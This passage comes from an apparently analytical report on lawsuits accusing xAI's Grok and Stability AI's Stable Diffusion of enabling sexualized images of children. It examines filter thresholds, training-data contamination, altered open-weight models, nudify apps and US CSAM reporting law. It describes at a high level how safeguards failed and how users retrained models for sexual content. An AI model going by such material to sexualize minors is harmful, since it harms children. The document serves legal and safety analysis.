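Bouchaud's rate for children is less than a third of the Center's. This may be partly because Bouchaud's sample ends just as the trend took off, and probably also because Bouchaud used a narrower definition. If the lower rate had held throughout, the total for children would be nearer 7,000 than 23,000. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, lost, and had an appeal pending in January. xAI's lawyers will probably mention this dispute, but sexualized images were a large share of the output in all three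 counts.

These studies covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. Jane Does 4 and 5 allege private use of the Grok app, for which the evidence is thinner and more disturbing. According to the March complaint, which cites Wired, a researcher reviewed 800 archived links to Grok Imagine pictures and videos in January and found that slightly under 10%, or just under 80 links, appeared to include CSAM. These were links that someone had found and archived, not a random sample, so the share cannot be applied to everything people made with Grok Imagine. The complaint's wording also suggests that only some of the material was photorealistic. Still, even a few dozen such files would mean that xAI's checks on Grok Imagine were failing.

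Findings from two organizations lend some support to the allegations. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported on January 8 that the British watchdog's analysts had found images of girls aged 11 to 13 that were criminal under UK law and appeared to come from Grok Imagine. Users of a dark web forum had said that they used Grok. AI Forensics separately reviewed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and passed material showing suspected minors to French regulators.

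### Can a model make sexual images of adults but not of children?

Much of the case against both companies rests on the premise that a model able to sexualize adults can also produce CSAM. In March the lawyers wrote that such a model "cannot be prevented" from doing so, and concluded that the only sure safeguard is to prohibit all sexually explicit images. In July, Annika Martin made a milder claim in Lieff Cabraser's announcement, that both companies knew models able to make explicit deepfakes of adults "would be equally capable" of making CSAM.

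Martin's version is close to the expert view. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, explained the mechanism in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance it wrote with AI companies. Some models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce CSAM. Removing known CSAM from the training data is therefore not enough, and Thorn advises addressing the risk of having both kinds of picture in the same training set. Thorn's list of companies that have publicly committed to the Safety by Design principles includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not xAI.

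Unlike the lawyers' conclusion, Thorn's advice leaves open the possibility that a developer could keep the adult content and remove the children. Creţu and colleagues tested this approach, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. They removed pictures of children from the training data, trained models on the rest, and checked whether the models could still produce a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the children. After filtering, the unwanted images were harder to produce but still not difficult, and the children in them looked older. The models also became worse at generating harmless subjects such as playgrounds. The researchers concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights are secret and none to open-weight models.

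This favours the plaintiffs, and the facts alleged about Grok may favour them further. Creţu and colleagues studied images made from text, where the model has to generate the child. When a user uploads a photo of a child, the model already has the child's likeness, so removing children from the training data would probably do less to prevent abuse than removing nudity.

But training data is only one safeguard, and the lawyers' claim that CSAM "cannot be prevented" covers all of them. What xAI did in January is evidence against that claim. In late December, about half of the Grok images that AI Forensics collected on X showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. xAI is unlikely to have retrained its image model in two weeks, and Grok's own website was still producing far more explicit pictures at the time. So xAI had apparently blocked most of these images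 on X with checks placed around a model that could still make them. No such check is perfect, and the lawyers are right if they mean that nobody can guarantee that a product that allows adult nudity will never produce CSAM.

I think the plaintiffs would do better to drop the absolute claim that CSAM is unpreventable, because xAI could reply that better filters would not have protected Jane Doe 4. Their lawyers can answer that xAI could have banned sexual images altogether, as they say every other major company with a large image generator did. That comparison is a little too generous to the other companies. Michigan Public reported that Google and OpenAI also updated their tools in 2025 in a way that let users strip people down to bikinis. Bikini pictures are usually not explicit, so the lawyers' comparison may still hold, but xAI was not the only company whose safeguards failed on photos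 of real people.

### What xAI has said and changed

xAI's first restriction was to charge. On January 8 or 9 it limited image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Before the change, verified users had made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. Lieff Cabraser argues that this merely ensured xAI would profit from any CSAM. xAI could answer that a subscriber is easier to identify than an anonymous user, which is true, although it helps only if the company passes the information on.

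The January 14 restriction was more substantial. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2026), xAI announced that nobody could use Grok any longer to edit pictures of real people in revealing clothes, and that Grok would not generate such pictures in places where the law forbids them. Berger Montague complained that the new policy had done nothing to stop the creation of these images in the United States. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's account on X began to ignore most requests for bikinis, but the limits did not extend to Grok's app or website. Those products matter most to Jane Does 4 and 5. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of suspected minors.

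Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X on January 15.

The companies' public replies have mostly been about users. Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", and TechSpot noted that an X spokesperson repeated the line to reporters. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That denial covers only Musk's own knowledge and leaves out images of children in bikinis or underwear.

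xAI has not given up adult content. Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", like an R-rated film, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The article, from June 2026, relayed an investigation in which Wired found fully explicit videos of apparently synthetic women and sexualized deepfakes of famous ones on Grok's website. Researchers told Wired that the filters xAI had added since January did seem to have reduced the undressing of real people. That is roughly what one would expect from a company that tightened its checks on photos and kept a model able to produce nudity.

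In July, NPR asked several chatbots to put a woman in a bikini, and Google's and OpenAI's refused. The free version of Grok returned an image-loading error, Michigan Public reported. A filter, a limit on free accounts or an ordinary fault could have caused the error. NPR did not report testing a paid account, and no journalist could lawfully repeat what the stepfather allegedly did.

His case may be a better test of the January restrictions than any of these. According to the amended complaint, xAI made its report to NCMEC in February after he made a new request about Jane Doe 4, weeks after the company said it had blocked such edits for everyone. It is unclear from public accounts how many of the 7,000 images were made before the change. If xAI's logs record that Grok kept altering her photo after January 14, the company will find it hard to argue that it had fixed the problem.

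## How Stability AI's open-weight models are tied to the Tennessee images

xAI's logs may settle much of the dispute over Jane Doe 4's photo. Stability AI probably has no such logs for the three Tennessee plaintiffs, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without contacting the company. The plaintiffs' lawyers have to connect Stability AI to the images through people it may never have dealt with, including those who altered its models and whoever built the app on the suspect's phone. The public evidence is much better at the start of this chain than at the end:

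| Link | Documented | Only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The dataset behind early Stable Diffusion models contained links to CSAM | Stability AI knew this when it released the first version |
| Released model | Version 2.0 had a strict filter on sexual training images, and 2.1 had a looser one | Stability AI removed safeguards from a later release to win users back |
| Altered versions | People made tens of thousands of sexual variants of Stable Diffusion | The app used Stable Diffusion or one of these variants |
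| Nudify app | Such apps exist, and researchers trace many of them to open-weight models | This app relied on Stability AI's tools |
| Phone and image | Nothing public beyond accounts of what police told the families | The suspect used the app to make the images |

### What the training data contained

The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each paired with a caption taken from the text that websites supply for people who can't see the image. A nonprofit called LAION released it in March 2022, and Stability AI funded its development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION's software scored each picture for how likely it was to be unsafe, which mostly meant sexual. Developers who wanted to train a model had to download the pictures themselves and could use the scores to leave some out.

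Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for CSAM. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that could not lawfully go looking through such pictures. The search therefore relied mainly on fingerprints, like the identifiers in NCMEC's database. Thiel explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

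1. Thiel's team took entries that LAION's software had scored as most likely to be unsafe and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known CSAM.
2. The team sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such material, so that they could weed out mistakes.
3. The confirmed matches helped the team find hundreds of thousands of other entries with similar subjects, which it also submitted to PhotoDNA.
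4. A classifier from Thorn looked for CSAM that was not on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the likeliest results.
5. The team compared exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images, and some of the known images had come from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

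According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team went through more than 32 million entries. It found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number is higher, partly because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that it could be two to five times the number found. Even at five times, CSAM would make up about one in 360,000 entries of the full dataset.

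These figures describe the dataset and don't measure how much the illegal pictures changed what a model could do. In the passage that 404 Media quoted, the report said the CSAM did not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's output beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity with children, but that it "likely does still exert influence". The report also warned that repeated copies of the same picture could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

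The adult pornography in the training data was probably far more important to the Tennessee images than the CSAM was. Thiel told Hendrix that developers had trained the first Stable Diffusion models on a broad cross-section of the dataset that included both adult sexual activity and ordinary pictures of children. As with Grok, the uploaded photo supplies the child's likeness, so the model mainly has to generate a nude body. The CSAM in the training data therefore does little to explain how an app could turn a girl's homecoming photo into a nude image, although "trained on CSAM" may be the most damaging phrase in the case against Stability AI.

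The plaintiffs also have to show what Stability AI knew. According to CyberScoop, they allege that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that its training data included CSAM. The Stanford study came out in December 2023, 16 months after the release. Before then, Thiel said, people in the field had only anecdotes. 404 Media found messages showing that LAION's leaders were aware as early as 2021 that the data might include CSAM. Stability AI's staff may have heard the same concerns, because the company funded LAION. But that would show only that they knew of a risk, and the plaintiffs will probably need internal emails to show that they knew the data contained CSAM.

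LAION withdrew the dataset when the study appeared. In August 2024 it put a version back online with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media reported in *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The cleaning protects models trained later, but it did not change versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, which people had been downloading since 2022.

### How the filter changed between versions

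Stable Diffusion grew out of work by academics in Munich and the start-up Runway, with computing power from Stability AI. When Stability AI released it in August 2022, the safeguards were a licence, a user agreement, beta testing and a classifier to block sexual images. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the classifier off, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere. The researchers contrast Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. OpenAI said it had filtered sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, so filtering was already an established option when Stability AI released its first version. OpenAI also kept the model on its own servers, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images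 of particular people.

Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022, though Kamachee and colleagues credit Stability AI with all the 1.x models. Stability AI asked the hosting site to take it down and then withdrew the request. A Stability AI executive wrote at the time that the company had been holding the version back to work on preventing illegal uses. Runway's role as publisher helps Stability AI, because 1.5 has the worst record of any version. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn called it "a uniquely high risk" and said that models based on it were still the most popular means of making AI-generated CSAM in dark web communities. But the executive's statement also suggests that Stability AI understood the danger two months after its first release.

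Stability AI used LAION's scores to filter the training pictures for version 2.0, which it released in November 2022. According to its technical notes, the filter dropped any picture that scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that LAION's software gave it more than about a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe. According to Thiel, most of the CSAM in the dataset scored above 0.9, so this filter should have removed most of it. Michigan Public, citing The Verge, reported that Stability AI said at the time that the filter was meant to restrict the model's ability to generate CSAM.

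Many users disliked the result, and one called it "censorship". Kamachee and colleagues found one Reddit user who said people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual content, and another who wrote that it was poor for "celebrities, artists, and NSFW content" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual material).

About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it made by training 2.0 further with what *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) called "a much more lenient filtering threshold". The technical notes give the new cut-off as 0.98, which would have let back in some of the CSAM that Thiel later found. Stability AI explained that the first filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made it harder to generate people well.

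In July 2023 the company released SDXL, a larger model. Its technical report did not give the amount of sexual material in the training data. Version 3.0 came out in 2024, followed by 3.5. *Getty Images v. StabilityAI* (2025), a copyright complaint by the photo agency, lists both among the later models. For version 3, Stability AI again said it had filtered out sexually explicit training images, and users again complained, this time about distorted bodies. So even if the company loosened its safeguards for SDXL, it appears to have tightened them again afterwards.

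### Which release the plaintiffs probably mean

Lieff Cabraser says that Stability AI stripped the restrictions "from its next release" after the safer version proved less popular. Read literally, that means Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the lawyers more likely mean SDXL. CyberScoop reported that the complaint describes the users' reaction with the words "disgruntled", "prude" and "unpopular". "Prude" also appears in a Reddit post quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, who date the apparent return to sexual training data to SDXL. Annika Martin told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the company had rolled the safeguards back "so that everybody would want to use their model again". That also fits SDXL better, since many people adopted it and 2.1 never became popular.

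The plaintiffs face an awkward choice between 2.1 and SDXL. The loosening of the filter in 2.1 is on the public record, but hardly anyone seems to have used that version for sexual images. People used SDXL heavily for them, but its filter is not on the public record. Kamachee and colleagues inferred from how people used the model that Stability AI "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual content.

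One set of tests is hard to reconcile with the claim that Stability AI simply removed its safeguards. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL produced from the same kinds of prompt. Version 1.5 consistently generated many unsafe images. Version 2.1 handled openly sexual prompts better, though some prompts about art still produced sexual images. SDXL showed a "significant safety improvement" over both, especially for sexual content.

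Both findings can be true, because these tests used the models as released, while much of the sexual content online comes from versions that users have altered. A model that rarely produces nudity by default can still be easy to retrain to do so. For a nudify app, ease of retraining matters more than default behavior. But the plaintiffs would then need evidence about how SDXL behaves after retraining and whether its training data made retraining easier.

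### What the version comparison measured

The comparison of Stable Diffusion versions is a small part of Kamachee and colleagues' paper, which is mostly about video generators. They used three common terms for sexual content to search Civitai, a website where people share altered models and the pictures they make with them. They counted the results for each generation of Stable Diffusion, as well as the number of altered models that users had tagged as sexual.

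| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Filter on sexual training images | Weak or none | Strict in 2.0, looser in 2.1 | Not disclosed |
| Search results for sexual content | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Altered models tagged sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per 100 other models | 49 | 20 | 69 |

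Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, and the SDXL total suggests that all three searches reached that limit. The results therefore can't show how much more sexual content people made with SDXL than with version 1.x. But the gap between either model and version 2.x is far too large for the limit to explain.

People also made far fewer non-sexual variants of version 2.x. The ratios imply about 76,000 for version 1.x and about 930 for version 2.x, or roughly 80 times fewer. Sexual variants were about 200 times fewer. Most of the drop in sexual variants therefore coincided with a general lack of interest in version 2.x, and the remaining factor of about 2.5 reflects a lower proportion of sexual variants among those that people did make. The filter may have caused some of that general lack of interest too, if many of the people who put the most work into altering models wanted sexual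 images.

Civitai itself also changed over time. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cited earlier research in which the share of images classed as unsafe rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. SDXL was new and popular in those months, so its high share of sexual content may partly reflect who was using the site by then.

Kamachee and colleagues acknowledged that changes in the models' design and in users' preferences may have contributed. They had to use sexual content in general as a stand-in for abusive images, because searching for abusive images raises legal and ethical problems. Their work makes a good case that filtering reduces sexual use of a model, but it cannot show why Stability AI made SDXL the way it did or which version the Tennessee app used.

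### Popularity or better pictures of people

Martin told NPR that Stability AI knew how to rein in this behaviour and "chose not to for profit". The company did know of a remedy, since it had adopted a filter in version 2.0 and explained its purpose. It is less clear why the company later loosened that filter.

Stability AI's explanation in 2022 was that the filter had removed too many images of people. This is plausible, because a cut-off of 0.1 is very strict and nudity detectors tend to flag swimwear, sport and other harmless pictures with bare skin. A model trained on fewer images of bodies will usually draw them worse. The complaints about version 3 in 2024 fit the same pattern, although a model can draw bodies badly for other reasons.

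Version 2.0 also differed in ways unrelated to nudity. Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets the user's prompt, so prompts that named an artist or a celebrity stopped working as people expected. Add-ons that users had made for version 1 were incompatible with version 2.0. SDXL was larger and produced sharper pictures. Any of these changes could have led users to switch from one version to another.

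Still, the wish for better pictures of people doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs' argument. If its filter was too strict, Stability AI could have looked for a more accurate one or checked pictures near the cut-off more carefully. Moving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 was cruder, because it readmitted much of the pornography along with the beach photos. The explanation also doesn't account for the company's silence about the SDXL training data. If it had kept a strict filter, it had good reason to say so after its announcement about version 2.0.

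The two motives are also hard to separate. Users wanted convincing human bodies, and some of them wanted naked ones. Emails from late 2022 and the first half of 2023 might show whether Stability AI's managers discussed lost users, poor anatomy or the risk of CSAM when they decided what to train SDXL on. The public evidence so far supports the claim that Stability AI loosened a safeguard after complaints, but it doesn't establish that the company did so because users wanted sexual images.

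### From a released model to a nudify app

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on pictures they choose, which takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. They can publish the altered version, and others can alter it again. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers release models, a few websites distribute them, many users specialise them, and app makers add a simple interface. The person using the app needs no technical skill and may not know that Stable Diffusion exists.

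Thiel told Hendrix in December 2023 that there were probably thousands of models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had made sexual images of schoolchildren with models that appeared to be derived from Stable Diffusion. He did not say this with certainty, because it is difficult to identify a model from its images alone.

By late 2025, app makers had other models to choose from. Kamachee and colleagues name Stable Diffusion and Flux, which another company released in 2024, as the main image models used for this kind of abuse. So although nudify apps often use Stable Diffusion, this one may have used a different model.

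Stability AI can also argue that a stricter SDXL would have made no difference. Version 1 was already on thousands of computers, and an app maker could have used that instead. A developer can also teach a filtered model to produce sexual images, given enough extra training. Creţu and colleagues found in the earlier experiment that even removing images of children from the training data gave no real protection once people could retrain the model.

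Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. In their view, making abuse harder prevents some of it, even if determined people find another way. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where researchers found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They add that many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill.

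The argument makes sense for the total amount of abuse, but it is weaker for the Tennessee images. The suspect allegedly used a finished app, so its developer would have faced the extra difficulty. A business that expects paying customers has the skill and motive to overcome that difficulty or to choose an older model. A stricter SDXL might still have made the app worse or more expensive, or delayed its release. For their state-law claims, the plaintiffs will have to show that the difference was large enough to establish legal causation.

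### Why Stability AI can't recall a model or see its use

It is hard to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In 2023, Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures. Runway removed its official copy of version 1.5 in August 2024, but other users who had copies put them online again. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and posted them on another site.

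Stability AI also can't see what people do with copies of its models, so it would have no suspicious account to close and no image to check or report to NCMEC. Its contract terms don't solve this, because the company rarely learns when someone breaks them.

Stability AI also runs paid online services, and the *Getty Images v. Stability AI* complaint describes several that create new versions of an uploaded picture. If the Tennessee app sent its requests to one of these services, Stability AI would have received the girls' photos, and the case against it would be much more like the case against xAI. Some newer models also require large businesses to buy a licence, which could leave a record of the customer. But the licences for version 1 and SDXL let developers build commercial apps without paying or telling the company.

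The plaintiffs' best response is that Stability AI knew all this before it released anything. A company that cannot correct a mistake later has more reason to be careful at the start. Protections built into the weights, such as leaving sexual pictures out of the training data, hold up best after a model is downloaded. Kamachee and colleagues also describe newer methods that suppress what a model has already learned, including one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining. Those methods are not a fair standard for SDXL because the research dates from 2025, but filtering the training data is, because Stability AI had already done it in 2022.

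### How Stability AI has responded

In a statement to NPR, carried by Michigan Public, Stability AI rejected the suggestion that safety is not a priority and said it works regularly with civil society groups and other technology companies to strengthen its safeguards. *Woman Claims Stepdad Used AI To Turn Photos Of Her* (2026), a radio station's news report, quotes a fuller statement from August. In it, the company said that it was committed to preventing misuse of AI, including for CSAM, that it worked with US and international law enforcement, and that it had implemented "robust safeguards" since taking over development of the Stable Diffusion models in late 2022.

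The company chose the date carefully. It distances Stability AI from version 1, including the release with the closest documented link to CSAM, and limits the statement to the period starting around version 2.0. That may be reasonable for 1.5, which Runway published. It is less convincing for the first release in August 2022, which Stability AI announced and promoted as its own. The statement also covers the period in which the company loosened the filter for 2.1 and released SDXL.

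After the Stanford study, Stability AI said its training-data filters "remove unsafe content from reaching the models", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford Internet Observatory finds 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse material* (2023), a post on a legal blog. The company has also signed up to Thorn's Safety by Design principles. Neither statement includes the threshold it used for SDXL, or any test of how easily users could retrain the model to produce sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues asked the makers of ten video models for more information about their safeguards, and the only reply came from a company other than Stability AI.

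The licence that came with version 1 forbade using the model to exploit or harm minors. Stability AI's acceptable use policy also prohibits CSAM, and in July 2025, a few months before the Tennessee suspect's arrest, the company widened it to bar sexually explicit content in general. These terms help Stability AI argue that the app's developer and the suspect acted against its wishes, but they would not have stopped either of them. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model.

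### Why the name of the app matters

The sentence NPR quoted from the amended complaint ties the app to Stability AI's "image-producing tools" but doesn't name the app or the model version, and what the plaintiffs can prove depends on both.

The version inside the app could strengthen one part of the case while weakening another:

- If the app used version 1.5, the evidence about CSAM in the training data is at its strongest. But Runway published that version, and anything Stability AI did to later models would be irrelevant.
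- If it used SDXL, the claim about removing safeguards fits. But the training data is undisclosed, so there is no public evidence that it contained CSAM.
- If it used version 2.0 or 2.1, the plaintiffs would be suing over the models that people seem to have used least for sexual images.
- If it used version 3 or 3.5, they would have to explain why the filtering that Stability AI described was not enough.

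The dates of the photos don't help much. All these versions were available by the time someone took the homecoming picture in September 2025.

The video that Jane Doe 1 received along with still images also fits the July allegation poorly. In March the lawyers referred to Grok's "image- and video-producing tools", but the July sentence mentions only image tools. Stability AI has a video model, Stable Video Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues found that it made up 46% of the search results for open video models on the sexual Reddit forums they examined, compared with 24% on the ordinary ones. People can also make short videos by adding other software to an image model. Alternatively, the app may have used another company's model for video.

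The suspect's phone could show which app he installed, when he used it and which files he saved, but it may not show which model made the images. If the app sent photos to a server, the model was never on his phone. To identify it, the plaintiffs would need the developer's code, its server records or its contracts with other companies. In March, Lieff Cabraser described the businesses that resell this technology as "often located abroad". A US court may have trouble making foreign businesses hand over evidence.

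## How companies report abuse images, and the claim that xAI withheld an IP address

xAI, which held the records about Jane Doe 4's photo, is a California company well within reach of US investigators. The plaintiffs allege that it still kept the most useful record from them. According to the amended complaint, xAI's one report about her left out the user's IP address, the number that an internet provider assigns to a customer's connection, and the company then ignored investigators who asked for it. The allegation is damaging, but leaving out the address was not necessarily illegal. Companies must report CSAM they know about, but Congress lets them decide what to put in the report.

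### How a report reaches the police

The CyberTipline is the largest source of leads on child sexual exploitation for police in the US and abroad, according to Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee by a NCMEC vice president. When the suspect is in the US, a report normally goes through these steps:

1. A company finds suspected CSAM on its service. Its software may flag a file or a prompt, or a user may complain.
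2. The company files a report with the CyberTipline and attaches whatever files and account details it chooses.
3. NCMEC's staff and software review the report. They label new images, match known ones, look for signs that a child is in immediate danger, and use the IP address or other details to estimate where the user is.
4. NCMEC makes the report available to police in that area, usually an Internet Crimes Against Children task force, a team of state and local investigators who specialise in these cases.
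5. The investigators look up which internet provider controls the IP address and send it a subpoena, a legal demand for records, asking which customer was using the address at the time. With a name and a street address, they can ask a judge for a warrant to search the home.

The IP address therefore helps NCMEC choose the right police force and helps that force find the right household. Without a location, NCMEC can make the report available to federal agencies but can't refer it to the local investigators who would normally take the case. Police can sometimes use an email address or phone number instead, but this takes longer because they first have to ask the email or phone company for its records.

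An IP address identifies an internet connection, not the person using it, and a suspect can hide their address by routing traffic through another company's server. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so investigators also need the exact time and a port number to help tell those customers apart. They also have to act quickly, because internet providers keep records of who used which address for only a limited period.

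NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows how often these details are missing. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, and in more than 10% of the companies' reports it could not tell where the offence had happened. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, which usually means user details, images and a possible location. It labelled more than 4.5 million other reports "informational". NCMEC also uses that label for viral images that many people have already reported, so it isn't always a criticism of the company.

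### What the law requires in a report

18 U.S.C. § 2258A requires a company to report an apparent child-pornography offence to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The company may also report signs that someone is planning such an offence, but does not have to. In 2024, the U.S. Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children through the REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act*).

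"Actual knowledge" is a strict condition. *Testimony of Lauren Coffren* (Coffren, 2025), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee on NCMEC's behalf, states that the law does not require companies to look for CSAM. A company that checks very little of what its model produces will therefore have less to report than a more careful competitor. Congress left searching voluntary because, if the government ordered companies to search their users' files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as its agents and needed a warrant.

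That reason applies less to the contents of a report, since a company can attach an IP address it already holds without searching anyone's files. But Congress made the contents voluntary too. According to the U.S. Code (2022), a report may include the user's email address, IP address and other identifying information "at the sole discretion of the provider", and the images are also optional. Michigan Public noted that NCMEC has blamed the lack of required contents for many of the reports that police cannot use.

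The fines are for knowingly and willfully failing to report, not for filing a bad report. The REPORT Act raised the maximum for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. For a repeat failure, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000, respectively. The Attorney General is responsible for enforcing the fines. Victims have no express right to sue under § 2258A, so the plaintiffs have to use a bad report to support another claim, such as negligence. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed such a claim over slow reporting to proceed.

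The same Act requires a company to preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. This duty also covers material stored with the reported content, so it may extend to some of the images that xAI did not send. For a report made in February 2026, the year ends in February 2027, probably long before any trial. The lawsuit should protect the evidence after that, because a company being sued has to keep relevant records, but the plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to get xAI to commit to this in writing.

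### When a company is immune

Congress also protected companies from lawsuits over their reporting. Under § 2258B, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2258B Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling* (2026), nobody can bring a civil claim against a company "arising from the performance of" its reporting or preservation duties. The immunity does not apply if the company

- engaged in intentional misconduct,
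- acted, or failed to act, with actual malice,
- did so with reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, or
- did so for a purpose unrelated to its legal duties.

The plaintiffs can argue that they are suing over what xAI did not do, and that leaving out the useful parts of a report is not "performance" of a duty to report. xAI can reply, with good support in the text, that three of the exceptions to the immunity apply to a company that "acted, or failed to act", and that Congress would have had little need to mention failures to act if the immunity never covered them.

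If xAI is right about that, the plaintiffs need an exception. Intentional misconduct looks the most promising, provided they can show that someone at xAI read the investigators' requests and decided not to answer. Recklessness is harder to prove here because the statute refers to physical injury, and most of the harm that Jane Doe 4 describes is psychological. None of this affects the claim that Grok produced the images, because that claim doesn't depend on how xAI reported them.

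### The separate duty to answer a subpoena or warrant

After police receive a report, they can ask the company for more information. A different law, the Stored Communications Act, governs those requests, mainly in 18 U.S.C. § 2703. Investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account records, including the user's name, session times and IP addresses. They generally need a warrant to get prompts and pictures.

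A company cannot legally ignore a valid subpoena or warrant. It can object in court, but if it does not respond, investigators can ask a judge to enforce the demand, and the judge can hold the company in contempt. A detective's emailed question is not legally enforceable. The Act generally forbids companies to give customer records to the police without legal process, with exceptions including emergencies and reports to NCMEC.

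### The inquiry into Jane Doe 4's images

The public account of the inquiry comes from the plaintiffs' side. Lieff Cabraser and the news reports on the amended complaint give this order of events:

- In February 2026, after a new request from the stepfather, xAI sent NCMEC its only report about Jane Doe 4.
- The report contained the original family photo, but none of the images that Grok had made and no IP address.
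- Investigators repeatedly asked xAI for the IP address. According to CyberScoop, they also asked for the thousands of generated images. xAI did not respond, which Lieff Cabraser says held up the inquiry "for weeks".
- Police eventually identified the stepfather, searched his devices and charged him, two days before his death.

Jane Doe 4 said in her statement that xAI "had everything they needed" to help the police and "went silent". xAI did not respond to questions from NPR or CyberScoop. Michigan Public reported that NCMEC declined to comment to NPR and that the Wyoming Division of Criminal Investigation, whose task force worked on the case, did not reply.

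The public accounts leave out how the police eventually found him. If xAI finally answered, the dispute is over a delay. If investigators traced him some other way, perhaps through the people he traded with, xAI may never have helped. The length of the delay also matters, because the plaintiffs could try to show that he made or traded more images during those weeks. That would tie xAI's silence to a specific harm instead of to a slower investigation.

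The lone photo may have an innocent explanation if xAI's software reacted to the stepfather's prompt and automatically attached only the file he had uploaded. NCMEC received over 30,000 reports in 2025 about people who tried to make AI-generated CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt. But a person reviewing the account would presumably have found the earlier images, so this explanation suggests that nobody reviewed the account or that a reviewer left those images out of the report.

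### Which duty xAI is said to have breached

Lieff Cabraser treated the two duties together in its July announcement. It accused xAI of repeatedly failing "to properly report" CSAM, which concerns the CyberTipline, and of obstructing a police investigation, which concerns what xAI did afterwards.

Leaving out the IP address probably did not breach § 2258A, even if it hurt the inquiry, because the statute left that choice to xAI. The same goes for not attaching the generated images. The plaintiffs have a better argument about the reports that xAI never made. If xAI had actual knowledge of abusive images that Grok had made from this photo before February, it had to report them as soon as reasonably possible. xAI could answer that it did not know about them, and that an automated alert that no employee read is not actual knowledge. The dates and contents of its internal alerts would therefore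 matter more than the missing address.

The unanswered requests could be the most serious failure, but only if they came with legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant. Lieff Cabraser, Michigan Public and CyberScoop refer to "requests" and mention neither. xAI has little excuse if investigators served a subpoena and the company ignored it for weeks. If they sent emails, xAI can say that it was entitled, and in some circumstances obliged, to wait for a subpoena. Even then, it would be hard to justify not replying at all, since xAI could have told the police in one line what to send.

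### What xAI told the Senate

xAI's most detailed public statement on its reporting is a letter from April 2026, about three months before Jane Doe 4 joined the case. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, had asked eight companies about the quality of their reports. In a letter to Musk, Grassley (2026) asked specifically what xAI had done to improve its location information.

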